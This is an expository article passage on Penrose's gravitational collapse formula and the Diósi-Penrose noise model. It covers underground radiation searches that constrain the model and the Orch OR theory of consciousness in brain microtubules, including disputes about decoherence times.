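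A more damaging criticism comes from the physicist Joy Christian, who accepts Penrose's general scheme for the sake of argument in *Why the Quantum Must Yield to Gravity*, but calculates that in the strictly Newtonian regime the energy uncertainty is zero, so the superposition lasts forever. Penrose's proposed experiments take place in that regime because small, slow lumps have very weak gravity. Howl and colleagues use Newton's equations to calculate the size of E<sub>G</sub>, but argue that the equivalence principle still holds when gravity is weak. They agree that without that principle there would be no reason to expect any uncertainty. Whether the formula applies to a small lump therefore depends on how much of general relativity still holds when gravity is almost Newtonian.

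### A water droplet

A droplet of water one micrometre in radius has a mass *m* of about 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg. Its gravitational self-energy is roughly G*m*²/R, where R is the radius, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³³ joules. That is more than a hundred trillion times smaller than the energy of one photon of visible light. But ħ is also tiny, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and dividing it by the self-energy gives about 0.09 seconds.

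For a uniform ball whose two positions are far apart, the convention above gives E<sub>G</sub> = 6G*m*²/5R, which shortens the time slightly to 0.075 seconds. By either estimate, the droplet could stay in two places at once for just under a tenth of a second.

Tjerk Oosterkamp and Jan Zaanen's *A clock containing a massive object in a superposition of states* (2014) derives Penrose's expression, and so the same number, from the fact that clocks run slow near a mass. At the droplet's surface, clocks slow by only about 3 parts in 10³⁶. This matters because, by Einstein's relation between mass and energy, the phase of the droplet's quantum state turns like a clock hand through about 3.6 × 10³⁶ radians every second. The presence or absence of the droplet's gravity at a given position therefore changes this rate by about 11 radians per second, or one radian every 0.09 seconds.

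The collapse time depends steeply on size. Mass grows as R³, so G*m*²/R grows as R⁵ and τ shrinks as R⁻⁵. Making the droplet ten times smaller makes the superposition last 100,000 times longer:

| Radius of droplet | Mass | E<sub>G</sub>, positions far apart | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 micrometres | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁸ J | about 2 hours |
| 1 micrometre | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 1.4 × 10⁻³³ J | 0.075 seconds |
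| 10 micrometres | 4.2 × 10⁻¹² kg | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁸ J | 0.75 millionths of a second |

This lets Penrose explain why atoms stay in superposition while tables never seem to. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that an isolated electron might take thousands of years or more to collapse. They also state that a ten-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than the Planck time of 10⁻⁴³ seconds, but this seems to be a mistake, since a ten-kilogram ball of water would collapse in about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ seconds. That is still much too short for anyone to notice.

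Distance matters less than mass once the two positions no longer overlap. If the two versions of the one-micrometre droplet are just touching, τ is about 0.13 seconds, and moving them to opposite ends of the laboratory only reduces it to 0.075 seconds. If they are a tenth of a micrometre apart and overlap almost completely, τ is about 19 seconds.

For very small displacements, E<sub>G</sub> also depends on how finely one describes the matter. Nearly all the mass of a solid is in its atomic nuclei, and Hameroff and Penrose warn that, for a shift as small as the width of a nucleus, treating the solid as uniform may give much too small a value. Diósi points out that the collapse rate becomes infinite for masses concentrated at points, and he suspects that the formula may need an extra constant, a shortest length below which the mass is smeared out. Penrose tries to avoid adding a constant by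 calculating the smearing from a modified Schrödinger equation that includes the particle's own gravity. The choice matters when one applies the formula to the proteins in microtubules.

### When it happens, and which alternative wins

The formula estimates only the average time a superposition takes to collapse. Hameroff and Penrose compare τ to the half-life of a radioactive atom and treat the moment of each collapse as random. Howl and colleagues make the simplest assumption, that the chance of collapse at any moment does not depend on how long the superposition has already lasted, so the probability that it survives for a time *t* is e<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>. If τ is 0.075 seconds, about 12 per cent of superposed droplets would collapse within the first hundredth of a second, and roughly one in 800 would last for half a second.

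The formula does not determine whether a droplet ends up on the left or the right. E<sub>G</sub> depends on the square of the difference between two gravitational fields, which stays the same when left and right are exchanged. It does not depend on the weights either. A droplet with weights of 0.6 for left and 0.8 for right has the same τ as one with equal weights, although the Born rule gives it a 36 per cent chance of being found on the left instead of 50 per cent. Anyone using the formula therefore needs a separate rule for the outcome.

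Penrose accepts the Born rule for most of nature. He wants his "subtle non-computational decision" to replace it only in the brain, where the decision would determine which alternative results from the collapse, not when the collapse happens.

Hameroff and Penrose explain why such a decision would go unnoticed in ordinary measurements. A superposed object usually becomes entangled with much of the material around it, and the displaced mass in those surroundings may supply most of E<sub>G</sub>. Collapse then comes sooner, and the surroundings add a random influence that completely masks any non-computable one, so the outcome looks like standard quantum chance. The difference would appear only in a well-isolated and suitably organised system.

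Measuring collapse times would therefore not test Penrose's main claim. Suppose an experimenter found that isolated droplets collapsed after 0.075 seconds on average, 500 times to the left and 500 times to the right. This would strongly support the formula, but the sequence of lefts and rights could have come from either chance or a non-computable rule that matched the Born probabilities.

Penrose's 2026 paper changes when the choice takes effect but gives no rule for making it. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. If the choice took effect only at the collapse, some of them would find that the right-hand version of a lump had disappeared while the left-hand version might still disappear too, so the lump could vanish altogether. To avoid this, Penrose proposes that the lump's "classical reality" follows the eventually chosen path from the moment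 the paths divide, while a separate "quantum reality" contains both paths until the collapse. The choice then appears to act backwards in time, but only in the quantum reality, which nobody can observe directly.

### The same collapse time from pure noise

Diósi's model shows that the formula has little to do with non-computability. He worked independently of Penrose and published first, in the 1980s. He started by asking how accurately instruments that obey quantum mechanics could measure a gravitational field.

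Suppose a physicist measures the field by letting a small test mass fall. If the mass is very light, quantum uncertainty in its momentum makes the measurement inaccurate. A heavier mass reduces this error but adds a gravitational field of its own, which is uncertain because the mass's position is uncertain. The best choice of mass leaves an error in the measured acceleration of about √(ħG/VT), where V is the volume over which the physicist averages and T is the duration of the measurement.

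Diósi then supposed that the gravitational field really fluctuates by this amount, even in empty space, so that the limit is not only one on measurement. The fluctuations are correlated between nearby places but independent from one moment to the next. In a superposed lump, the noise on the left turns one clock hand at random and the noise on the right turns the other. The angle between the hands follows a random walk, and its mean square grows in proportion to E<sub>G</sub>*t*/ħ. After about ħ/E<sub>G</sub>, the hands no longer have a definite relation, and the superposition is lost. For a lump with equal weights, Diósi describes the result as a random collapse, with probability 0.5 for each position.

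The later version with Tilloy works as if hidden detectors throughout space continuously measured where the mass is. The gravitational field follows their readings, which are partly random. Precise detectors would disturb matter a great deal, while imprecise ones would make the field very noisy. When the precision is set to minimize the total disturbance, the model yields τ = ħ/E<sub>G</sub> with no constant left to choose.

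Penrose and Diósi agree on how long a superposition lasts but, Diósi writes, disagree on whether it collapses smoothly, suddenly or in some other way. The noise in Diósi's model gives matter small kicks, which should warm it slightly, and laboratory experiments have looked for that warming. Penrose claims that his version produces none. Neither man has a complete theory, and Diósi writes that the hard task is to find a law of gravitational collapse that conserves energy and momentum.

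Diósi's model does not help Penrose's argument about minds, because a computer with a supply of random numbers could simulate it as accurately as anyone liked. In the model, gravity causes the collapse without an observer, and the lifetime is the one Penrose calculated, but nothing non-computable happens. Penrose's 2012 foreword mentions a different mechanism, in which the decay might result from chaotic behaviour in a modified Schrödinger equation. That would not help him either, because he classes chaotic systems as non-computable only in practice.

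### Why Penrose wants more than noise

Penrose links collapse to non-computability by elimination. If the Gödel argument requires an undiscovered law, he would look for it in the conflict between U and R, which he calls "the only big unknown, in physical laws, that could have genuine relevance here". He also expects the missing theory to be a major revolution, not a product of tinkering with the Schrödinger equation, partly because collapse has to act across distant entangled systems.

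Penrose's argument about the mind supports his claim that collapse is non-computable, and not the other way round. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) summarizes the reasoning in the same order, presenting collapse as the best candidate for the non-computability that the Gödel argument requires. Someone who rejects that argument can accept everything Penrose says about gravity and still expect the outcomes of collapse to be random. Accepting the argument gives a reason to look for a non-computable law but no indication of what the law is. Later proposals have tried to specify such a law.

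In his 2016 reply to Penrose, Aaronson argued that after 90 years of unbroken success for quantum mechanics, physicists should keep assuming that superposition has no exceptions until an experiment detects a deviation. On that assumption, any object that can be in either of two distinguishable states can also be in a superposition of them. He welcomed the experiments on gravitational collapse but bet that they would find nothing new.

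The 90 years of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all of it concerns objects so light that Penrose's formula predicts no visible effect. A droplet a tenth of a micrometre in radius could stay superposed for two hours, and an atom for vastly longer, so past experiments with atoms fit both theories. Still, Penrose has to justify the change he proposes, and even physicists who sympathise with his aims dispute his argument for it from general relativity.

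Aaronson also defends a second assumption, that a computer can simulate the laws of physics to any desired precision, using random numbers if necessary. The two assumptions could fail separately. If droplets collapsed at the time Penrose's law predicts, with outcomes that looked random, Aaronson would have to give up unmodified quantum mechanics but could still believe that physics is computable in this sense.

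## Underground detectors and other tests of gravitational collapse

Physicists have looked for a side effect of gravitational collapse, since nobody has yet held a droplet in two places at once and timed its collapse. In Diósi's model, the noise that causes collapse also constantly jostles every particle of matter, and jostled charged particles should emit faint radiation. Detectors deep underground are sensitive enough to pick it up.

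### Why collapse noise would make matter radiate

Each kick from the noise slightly changes a particle's momentum. The kicks come equally from all directions, so the average momentum stays the same, but the average of its square, and therefore the average kinetic energy, keeps growing. Matter should therefore warm up. The kicks also accelerate charged particles, which makes them radiate, so ordinary matter should occasionally emit a photon. Both effects should occur whether or not the matter is in a superposition, so experimenters can test the model without creating one.

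The model smears out the mass of each particle over a length R<sub>0</sub> to keep the collapse rate finite. A smaller R<sub>0</sub> makes collapse faster and the kicks harder, and the number of photons grows as 1/R<sub>0</sub>³.

McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, recounts that Diósi at first set R<sub>0</sub> to the size of an atomic nucleus, about a thousandth of a picometre (a picometre is a trillionth of a metre). Critics objected in 1990 that matter would then be detectably radioactive. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, estimate that with R<sub>0</sub> that small, a gas would also warm by about a ten-thousandth of a degree per second, or several degrees a day, which contradicts experiment. Diósi later treated R<sub>0</sub> as an unknown constant for experiments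 to measure.

Penrose avoids the extra constant by smearing each nucleus over the region in which quantum mechanics spreads its position. The size of this region depends on the material and its temperature. For a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen, it is about 5 picometres, compared with roughly 100 picometres between a nucleus and its electrons. Combining Diósi's noise with Penrose's length gives a definite prediction, which Donadi and colleagues set out to test.

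### Two months under a mountain

Donadi and colleagues, with Diósi among them, calculated the number of photons emitted per second at each frequency ω:

dΓ/dω = (2/3) · G e² N² N<sub>a</sub> / (π<sup>3/2</sup> ε<sub>0</sub> c³ R<sub>0</sub>³ ω)

Here N is the number of protons in each atom, N<sub>a</sub> is the number of atoms, e is the charge of a proton, c is the speed of light and ε<sub>0</sub> is the electric constant. The factor N² appears because, at the photon energies the team used, the wavelength is longer than a nucleus but shorter than an atom. The protons in a nucleus then radiate in step, so germanium's 32 protons give 32² = 1,024 times the radiation of one. The electrons are too far away to cancel this radiation. They add a smaller amount, which the team left out to be cautious.

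The detector was a germanium crystal 8 centimetres wide and 8 centimetres long, in which a photon produces an electrical pulse. The team surrounded it with copper and up to 30 centimetres of lead, and flushed the steel housing with nitrogen to keep out radon, a radioactive gas. The Gran Sasso laboratory in central Italy lies under 1.4 kilometres of rock, which reduces cosmic rays nearly a millionfold. Since any matter should radiate, the team also counted photons from the copper and other parts of the apparatus in its calculation.

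The team collected data for about 62 days in 2014 and 2015. They measured the radioactivity of each component and simulated how many counts it should cause. Between 1,000 and 3,800 kiloelectronvolts (keV), the simulation gave 506 counts, and the detector recorded 576. If R<sub>0</sub> were 5 picometres, the team's formula would add about 144,000 counts.

The surplus of 70 is around three times the usual chance fluctuation in a count of this size, but the simulated background has errors too. A later review, *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), reports no statistically compelling excess. The surplus also does not weaken the team's main result, that R<sub>0</sub> is greater than 54 picometres with 95 per cent probability, because that limit already allows for about 114 collapse photons. Penrose's value of R<sub>0</sub>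 for germanium is below the limit by a factor of eleven.

### Stronger limits since 2021

Two larger detectors, built for other purposes, have since tightened the limit. The Majorana Demonstrator, an array of germanium crystals in South Dakota, was built to detect a rare form of nuclear decay. Arnquist, Avignone and colleagues (2022), in *A Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator*, searched its data between 19 and 100 keV, where the model predicts more photons. The data were equivalent to monitoring 37.5 kilograms of germanium for a year. They found no sign of collapse, and their limit, corrected in 2023, is 254 picometres. This is nearly five times better than the Gran Sasso team's limit, which was calculated with the same formula.

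XENONnT, a dark-matter detector at Gran Sasso, contains several tonnes of liquid xenon. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) searched for the predicted radiation from 1 to 140 keV, with an exposure of 1.16 tonne-years. At the lower end of this range, the wavelength is about the width of an atom, so the waves from the electrons partly cancel those from the protons, which earlier searches had not allowed for. The search found no significant excess and gave a limit of 450 picometres at 95 per cent confidence. Comparing this limit directly with Majorana's understates the improvement, because the XENONnT calculation follows a convention in which the predicted radiation is 8π, or about 25, times weaker. When both limits are calculated with the same convention, Aprile and colleagues estimate an improvement of about a factor of five.

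Diósi's model remains viable if R<sub>0</sub> is large enough, but a very large R<sub>0</sub> would make collapse too slow to explain why people never see superpositions. If objects about 10 micrometres across must collapse within a hundredth of a second, roughly the time resolution of the human eye, R<sub>0</sub> can be at most about 100,000 picometres, which still leaves a wide range of possible values.

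The limits also depend on the assumption that the noise is "white", meaning equally strong at all frequencies. Noise that is weak at high frequencies could still cause collapse while producing few X-rays or gamma rays. Curceanu and colleagues accept this possibility but say that anyone who proposes such noise must specify its spectrum and test it against experiments at lower frequencies, such as measurements of heating and tiny forces.

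### Too much tubulin

In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi, Matthias Laubenstein, Kristian Piscicchia and Catalina Curceanu applied the Gran Sasso limit to orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), Penrose and Hameroff's theory that conscious events are organised collapses in the brain's microtubules. They asked how much tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, would have to be in superposition for a collapse to happen quickly enough.

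Hameroff and Penrose set the collapse time at 0.025 seconds, guided by brain rhythms of 40 cycles per second. The collapse-time formula then requires an E<sub>G</sub> of about 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules, around three times that of the one-micrometre droplet. According to McQueen, they reached this total with about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulin molecules by treating each carbon nucleus as a ball 0.0025 picometres in radius, with its two positions separated by a distance equal to that radius.

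The Gran Sasso limit does not allow such a small ball in Diósi's model. If the mass of a nucleus is smeared over at least 54 picometres, shifting it by 0.0025 picometres hardly changes the distribution of mass, and its contribution to E<sub>G</sub> falls by a factor of roughly ten trillion. Derakhshani and colleagues calculated that making up the difference would take about 4 × 10²³ tubulin molecules, while the whole brain contains only about 10²⁰, according to Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022). Allowing half a second for the collapse would cut the requirement by a factor of twenty, but that is still far more tubulin than the brain contains.

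They also considered a much larger separation of about 3 nanometres, comparable to the size of a tubulin molecule. This needs only about 10¹² molecules, about the number in a thousand neurons. But the brain would have to keep them in a single quantum state for 0.025 seconds, which is far beyond anything physicists have achieved with machines or large molecules. The team called Orch OR "highly implausible" if it relies on the simplest model of gravitational collapse.

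The case of nuclear-sized separations is more damaging, because no brain could meet the requirement. The objection to the larger separation is only that it would be extraordinarily difficult to achieve, and Hameroff and Penrose already accept that microtubules must do something no laboratory has done.

The team did not rule out Orch OR with a different collapse model, such as one that conserves energy, and planned to repeat the calculation once they had such a model. McQueen adds that the team did not consider versions based on other theories of random collapse, in which the strength and range of the noise are separate constants. He also points out that nobody had advocated the version the team refuted, since Hameroff and Penrose do not accept Diósi's noise.

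### Penrose's reply

Musser (2020) reported the Gran Sasso result in *One of quantum physics' greatest paradoxes may have lost its leading explanation*, where Penrose praised the experiment but denied that it tested his own version of the theory. He had never liked the idea of particles swerving at random, because the universe might then gain or lose energy. He was working on a new model that he said "doesn't produce a heating or radiation".

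McQueen explains that in Diósi's model, collapse gradually pushes a spread-out particle towards one place, and the push makes it radiate. Penrose's collapse is supposed to avoid this radiation because it is instantaneous and the choice takes effect retroactively, as in Penrose's 2026 paper, so the particle never has to jump and nothing accelerates it.

Donadi and colleagues argued that their experiment did apply to Penrose. If superpositions decay at random, as radioactive atoms do, with the lifetime Penrose calculated, they argued, then Diósi's equation follows, and with it the radiation. Penrose had made that assumption himself in his work with Howl and Fuentes. They therefore concluded in their 2021 paper that his proposal "in the present formulation, is ruled out".

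By 2026 some of the same physicists had narrowed this conclusion. Curceanu and colleagues, including Diósi, write that the experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's noise and Penrose's length, and that the collapse-time formula on its own "was not tested at all". They argue that Penrose has given a lifetime for superpositions but no law of motion, so no definite prediction about radiation follows from his argument.

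The narrower conclusion is safer, but it shows how little of Penrose's theory has been worked out. If the 2021 derivation is sound, he cannot avoid the radiation just by not writing down an equation. He has to change what a collapse does to a particle, and his proposal for retroactive collapse has no exact mathematics yet. McQueen defends him by arguing that the more precise theories have run into trouble with radiation and relativity, so it is reasonable to wait for better concepts. That is a good reason to keep working on the idea, but it is not evidence that the idea is correct.

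Giving up the noise also makes Penrose's version harder to test. Experimenters can test Diósi's model by looking for radiation with a germanium detector in a quiet laboratory. Penrose's version predicts no heating or radiation, so they can check only how long a superposition lasts, which requires putting a heavy object in two places at once. Penrose told Musser that it was not really possible to test his version. Taken literally, that is too pessimistic, since he had helped to design an experiment that would test it.

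### Putting something heavy in two places

In 2003 William Marshall, Christoph Simon, Penrose and Dik Bouwmeester proposed putting a tiny mirror into a superposition. A single photon would travel along both arms of an interferometer, which splits light and recombines it, and would push the mirror slightly in one arm. If the mirror stayed in superposition until it had swung back, the two parts of the photon's state could interfere again. If the superposition had collapsed before then, they would not interfere.

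Donadi and colleagues calculate that a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms would collapse in 2 to 13 milliseconds. Heat and stray gas molecules can also destroy interference in that time. An experimenter would therefore have to show that the loss of interference depended on the mirror's mass and displacement as Penrose's formula requires, and that it did not disappear with better cooling or a better vacuum.

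The superpositions that Donadi and colleagues listed in 2021 each lacked something the test needs:

| Object in superposition | Mass | Distance between positions | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubidium atoms | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ kg | half a metre | far too light |
| Large molecules | about 10⁻²³ kg | hundreds of nanometres | far too light |
| Vibrations shared by about 10¹⁶ carbon atoms | about 10⁻¹⁰ kg | about 10 picometres | lasted about a trillionth of a second |

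*Gravitationally-induced wave function collapse time for molecules* calculates that a small isolated molecule would take about a billion years to collapse, and that a crystal between molecular and everyday size could take days. The physicist Ivette Fuentes told Musser in 2020 that her team was working on clouds of 100 million sodium atoms cooled almost to absolute zero. Such a cloud weighs about as much as a water droplet 0.1 micrometres in radius, which could stay in superposition for two hours. The cloud is more spread out than the droplet, so it should last even longer. A useful test would need either far more atoms or a very long observation time.

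As of October 2026, Curceanu and colleagues report that a direct test still requires better laboratory techniques. Such a test could refute Penrose's formula without any assumption about noise. If a well-isolated mirror repeatedly stayed in superposition for much longer than the predicted time, the formula would be wrong even if collapse were retroactive.

### Photon counts and the choice of outcome

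None of the radiation searches involved a choice between two outcomes. The germanium and xenon were not in a prepared superposition, and the detectors counted photons that the noise should produce in any matter.

A positive result would not have helped Penrose's case about the mind, because it would have favoured a model in which collapse is random. According to the review *Collapse Models*, theorists put random collapse into such models "by hand" so that the outcomes follow the Born rule. The absence of radiation counts against some of these models, but it is as compatible with quantum mechanics without collapse as with a non-computable law.

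The mirror experiment could hurt Penrose's case more than help it. If heavy superpositions lasted longer than predicted, the physical event he relies on for the non-computable choice would not exist. If they collapsed at the predicted time, the event would be real, but its timing would not reveal how the outcome is chosen, and Penrose expects a mirror's outcomes to follow ordinary quantum chance.

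In *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), who are sympathetic to Orch OR, describe Penrose's law as deterministic and non-computable, and the principle behind it as "yet-to-be-formulated". Even an experimenter who had recorded a million collapses in a brain's microtubule would therefore have no predicted sequence to compare them with.

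## The microtubule model: how a collapse is supposed to change a thought

When Penrose published *The Emperor's New Mind*, he knew of nothing in the brain that could plausibly carry out a quantum computation. Hameroff had spent much of the 1980s modelling microtubules as tiny computers, and the two began working together in the early 1990s. In Orch OR, the theory they developed, each collapse affects what the brain does next. "Orch" stands for "orchestrated", meaning that the brain's signals organise the superposition before it collapses, so that the outcome is useful to the organism.

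### From a synapse to a collapse and back

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at contacts called synapses. If the combined signals bring the voltage across its membrane to a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse down its output fibre, the axon. Microtubules run through the whole cell, serving as scaffolding and as tracks along which motor proteins carry supplies. Each microtubule is 25 nanometres wide, and its wall is made of 13 columns of tubulin molecules, each molecule about 8 nanometres long. A neuron contains roughly a billion tubulins.

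In Hameroff's earlier, non-quantum model, each tubulin is in one of two states and switches according to the states of its six neighbours. Hameroff and Penrose calculate that a billion tubulins switching ten million times a second would perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, as many as conventional estimates give for the whole brain. But extra computing power is no help if understanding is not computation, so Orch OR adds a quantum stage. One of their examples is the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. Applied to that drawing, the sequence runs as follows:

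1. **Input.** Signals arriving at synapses set the states of tubulins. One possible route is an enzyme that responds to calcium and attaches phosphate groups to the microtubule wall.
2. **Superposition.** Many tubulins enter a superposition of their two states and become entangled. One overall pattern corresponds to the vase and another to the faces, and both are present together.
3. **Isolation.** Something shields the tubulins from their surroundings. The early candidates were a gel of the protein actin and layers of ordered water. The quantum state spreads to neighbouring neurons through gap junctions, small channels that connect the insides of two cells.
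4. **Growth.** More tubulins join the superposition, which raises its gravitational self-energy E<sub>G</sub> and shortens the time it can last.
5. **Collapse.** After a time of about ħ/E<sub>G</sub>, one pattern becomes real and the other disappears. The person consciously sees, say, the faces.
6. **Output.** The selected tubulin states influence whether the neurons fire. They also affect memory and the delivery of supplies to synapses. The shielding then lifts, new input arrives, and the cycle starts again, perhaps 40 times a second.

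For the last step, microtubules must somehow influence firing. Hameroff and Penrose point to recordings by Björn Naundorf and colleagues from the brains of awake animals, in which the voltage at which a neuron fired varied from one pulse to the next. They suggest that microtubules cause some of this variation. The recordings are consistent with that suggestion, but they do not show what causes the variation.

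### The numbers for a 25-millisecond event

A conscious moment of 25 milliseconds requires an E<sub>G</sub> of ħ/τ, or about 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules. To estimate how many tubulins that takes, Hameroff and Penrose treat every nucleus as carbon and assume that it is in two places a few femtometres apart (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre). A carbon nucleus has a mass *m* of 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, and they take its radius *r* to be 2.5 femtometres. Each nucleus contributes about G*m*²/*r*, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so reaching E<sub>G</sub> takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin weighs as much as roughly 9,000 carbon atoms, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose's figure is 2 × 10¹⁰, which is close enough for an estimate they call extremely rough. A moment lasting half a second would need about 10⁹.

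If 0.1 per cent of each neuron's tubulins take part, 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins correspond to 20,000 neurons. Hameroff and Penrose note that this matches other scientists' estimates that conscious experiences involve groups of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons. But the agreement doesn't test the theory, because nobody has measured the 0.1 per cent. If every tubulin took part, 20 neurons would be enough, and if one in 100,000 did, the event would need two million.

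The biophysicist Jack Tuszyński and colleagues asked how an energy as small as E<sub>G</sub> could affect a protein. At body temperature the typical energy of random molecular motion is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a trillion times E<sub>G</sub>. (Hameroff and Penrose's reply puts E<sub>G</sub> at 10⁻²⁹ joules, over 2,000 times what their own formula gives, which seems to be a slip.) They answer that E<sub>G</sub> is an uncertainty in energy that determines how long the superposition lasts, not energy that pushes on anything, and that the two alternatives have almost the same energy anyway. This answers the objection as Tuszyński put it, but does not explain how the superposition survives the molecular motion for 25 milliseconds.

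### What is in superposition?

Hameroff and Penrose have changed their minds about what the two tubulin states are. In early versions of Orch OR, the states were two shapes of the protein. They later replaced the shapes with two arrangements of electric charge in tubulin's aromatic rings, which are flat rings of atoms whose outer electrons are free to move. By 2014 they favoured magnetic states that depend on the spin of electrons, and perhaps also of nuclei.

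Criticism prompted some of these changes. In 2009 Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues argued that tubulin would have to break down GTP, a molecule that cells use as fuel, to change shape as the theory required. Doing this in step across many microtubules would take far too much energy and release far too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose agreed, called their early illustrations "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading", and said that no large change of shape was necessary.

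McKemmish and colleagues also objected to the electrical version. The mobile electrons in a single benzene ring spread around the whole ring, so they have no second arrangement to switch to. Hameroff and Penrose accepted this for one ring but replied that they had always meant groups of two or more, whose electron clouds can shift relative to one another. They propose that the 32 rings in each tubulin line up into pathways that wind around the microtubule.

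Spin is attractive because the surroundings disturb it less than they disturb electric charge, and nuclear spins can stay isolated for a long time. But Penrose's collapse depends on a difference in where mass is. In the electrical version, moving an electron by a nanometre might shift a nearby carbon nucleus by a few femtometres, which is where the displacement in the calculation above comes from. Hameroff and Penrose concede that the effect of spin on the position of nuclei is "less clear". If two spin states leave every nucleus in the same place, E<sub>G</sub> is close to zero and gravity practically never collapses the superposition. The spin version may therefore be the easiest to protect from disturbance but unable to produce the conscious event.

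### How long could the superposition last?

A dissolved ion near a superposition of charges causes decoherence, because the charges pull on it slightly differently in each alternative and its motion soon carries a record of which is which. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how fast this would happen in a microtubule:

τ ≈ *a*³ √(*mkT*) / (*N g q*² *s*)

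Here *a* is the distance to the nearest ion, *m* is the ion's mass and *kT* is the thermal energy. *N* is the number of superposed charges, *q* is the size of each charge, *g* is the constant in the law of electric force, and *s* is the distance between the two superposed positions. Tegmark considered a kink, a moving boundary between tubulins polarised in opposite directions, which carries about 1,000 charges along the tube. He put the nearest ion about 26 nanometres from the centre of the tube and took *s* to be at least the tube's diameter, 24 nanometres. The superposition would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, about 250 billion times shorter than Orch OR needs.

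Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, objected in 2002 that no one had proposed a superposed kink. In Orch OR each tubulin is in two states where it stands, and its nuclei move by femtometres. They put that distance into the formula. They also treated tubulin as a dipole, with positive and negative charges that largely cancel at a distance, and allowed for the way water and protein weaken electric forces. Finally, they supposed that actin gel and ordered water keep disturbing ions hundreds of nanometres away. The effect of each change is as follows:

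| Assumption | Decoherence time |
|---|---|
| Tegmark: charges superposed 24 nanometres apart | 10⁻¹³ s |
| Same formula, positions 2.5 femtometres apart | 10⁻⁶ s |
| Hagan and colleagues: dipole, and electric forces ten times weaker | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s |
| Hagan and colleagues: no disturbing ions within hundreds of nanometres | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s |
| Needed for a 25-millisecond event | 2.5 × 10⁻² s |

Most of the gap comes from the separation *s*. Replacing 24 nanometres with 2.5 femtometres lengthens the time by a factor of about ten million, and the dipole and the weaker forces lengthen it by another factor of 10 to 100. The gel and the water account for the remaining factor of a thousand.

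Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark had analysed a different model, but their choice of separation is hard to defend for the electrical version of Orch OR. In that version, the nuclei move by femtometres because electrons move by about a nanometre, and nearby ions interact with the electrons as well as the nuclei. With a separation of one nanometre, their formula gives a decoherence time of only 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, before including any protection from the gel. They also used the dipole of a single tubulin, whereas a conscious event needs 20 billion tubulins in one shared state. If the two alternatives leave the surroundings in distinguishable states at any one of those tubulins, the whole superposition is lost, so the larger state should be more fragile.

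Tegmark's formula may not be reliable. Hagan and colleagues point out that it gives superpositions shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, although experiments show the opposite. Their corrected version has the same fault. Tegmark's derivation also assumes that decoherence is faster than any other relevant motion, which they note is not true for the longer times they calculate. These problems weaken Tegmark's figure, but they also leave Hagan and colleagues' figure without a sound basis.

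Tegmark also made an argument that does not depend on the details of microtubules. A neuron that is both firing and not firing has about a million sodium ions in superposition across its membrane, and collisions destroy that state in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Any quantum system that exchanges information with neurons would therefore lose its superposition too, even if it were otherwise well protected. In Orch OR, the microtubules avoid this by computing in isolation and communicating with the neuron only afterwards, so no neuron has to be in a superposition of firing and not firing. This requires the shielding to go up and come down 40 times a second in thousands of neurons at once.

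Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues disputed the proposed protection in 2009. Orch OR relied partly on physicist Herbert Fröhlich's idea that molecules supplied with energy might gather it into one shared vibration. The critics distinguished a weak form of this effect, which is classical, from strong and coherent forms, which are quantum. They simulated a microtubule as a single line of tubulins and found that only the weak form could occur. Hameroff and Penrose replied that an earlier simulation of a two-dimensional sheet of tubulins had produced resonances whose pattern matched the places where other proteins attach to microtubules. But a matching pattern does not show that the vibration is quantum. In 2014 the critics published a comment on the revised theory and judged that it was not scientifically justified either.

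Hameroff and Penrose put more weight on experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan, which passed alternating current through single microtubules. The tubes normally conduct very poorly, but they conducted far better at certain frequencies, such as 8.9 million cycles a second. The group also reported a resonance at 10,000 cycles a second, and Hameroff and Penrose infer that quantum coherence lasts 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is just the time one cycle takes. A bell also has resonant frequencies, but we can't use them to work out how long it could stay in a quantum superposition.

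Because of these results, Hameroff and Penrose called the question of actin gel "moot", since coherence seemed to occur without it. But without the gel, Hagan and colleagues' estimate falls back to 10⁻⁴ seconds at best, hundreds of times too short for a 25-millisecond event.

Hameroff and Penrose have also proposed a version in which each collapse needs much less time. If two vibrations have frequencies of 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second, their combination rises and falls 40 times a second, like the slow beat of two slightly mistuned strings. Each collapse could then take 10⁻⁸ seconds while conscious moments followed the beat. This requires a larger superposition, because E<sub>G</sub> must rise as τ falls. A time 2.5 million times shorter needs 2.5 million times as many tubulins, about 5 × 10¹⁶, and they estimate that the event would involve a billion neurons, around one per cent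 of the brain.

This version also changes the role of a collapse, which now fixes the timing of an oscillation between two patterns instead of selecting one of them. The beat frequency depends only on the difference between two energies, which is an ordinary computable quantity. It is not clear how such a collapse would decide between the vase and the faces, and the authors call the idea tentative.

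### Light in microtubules

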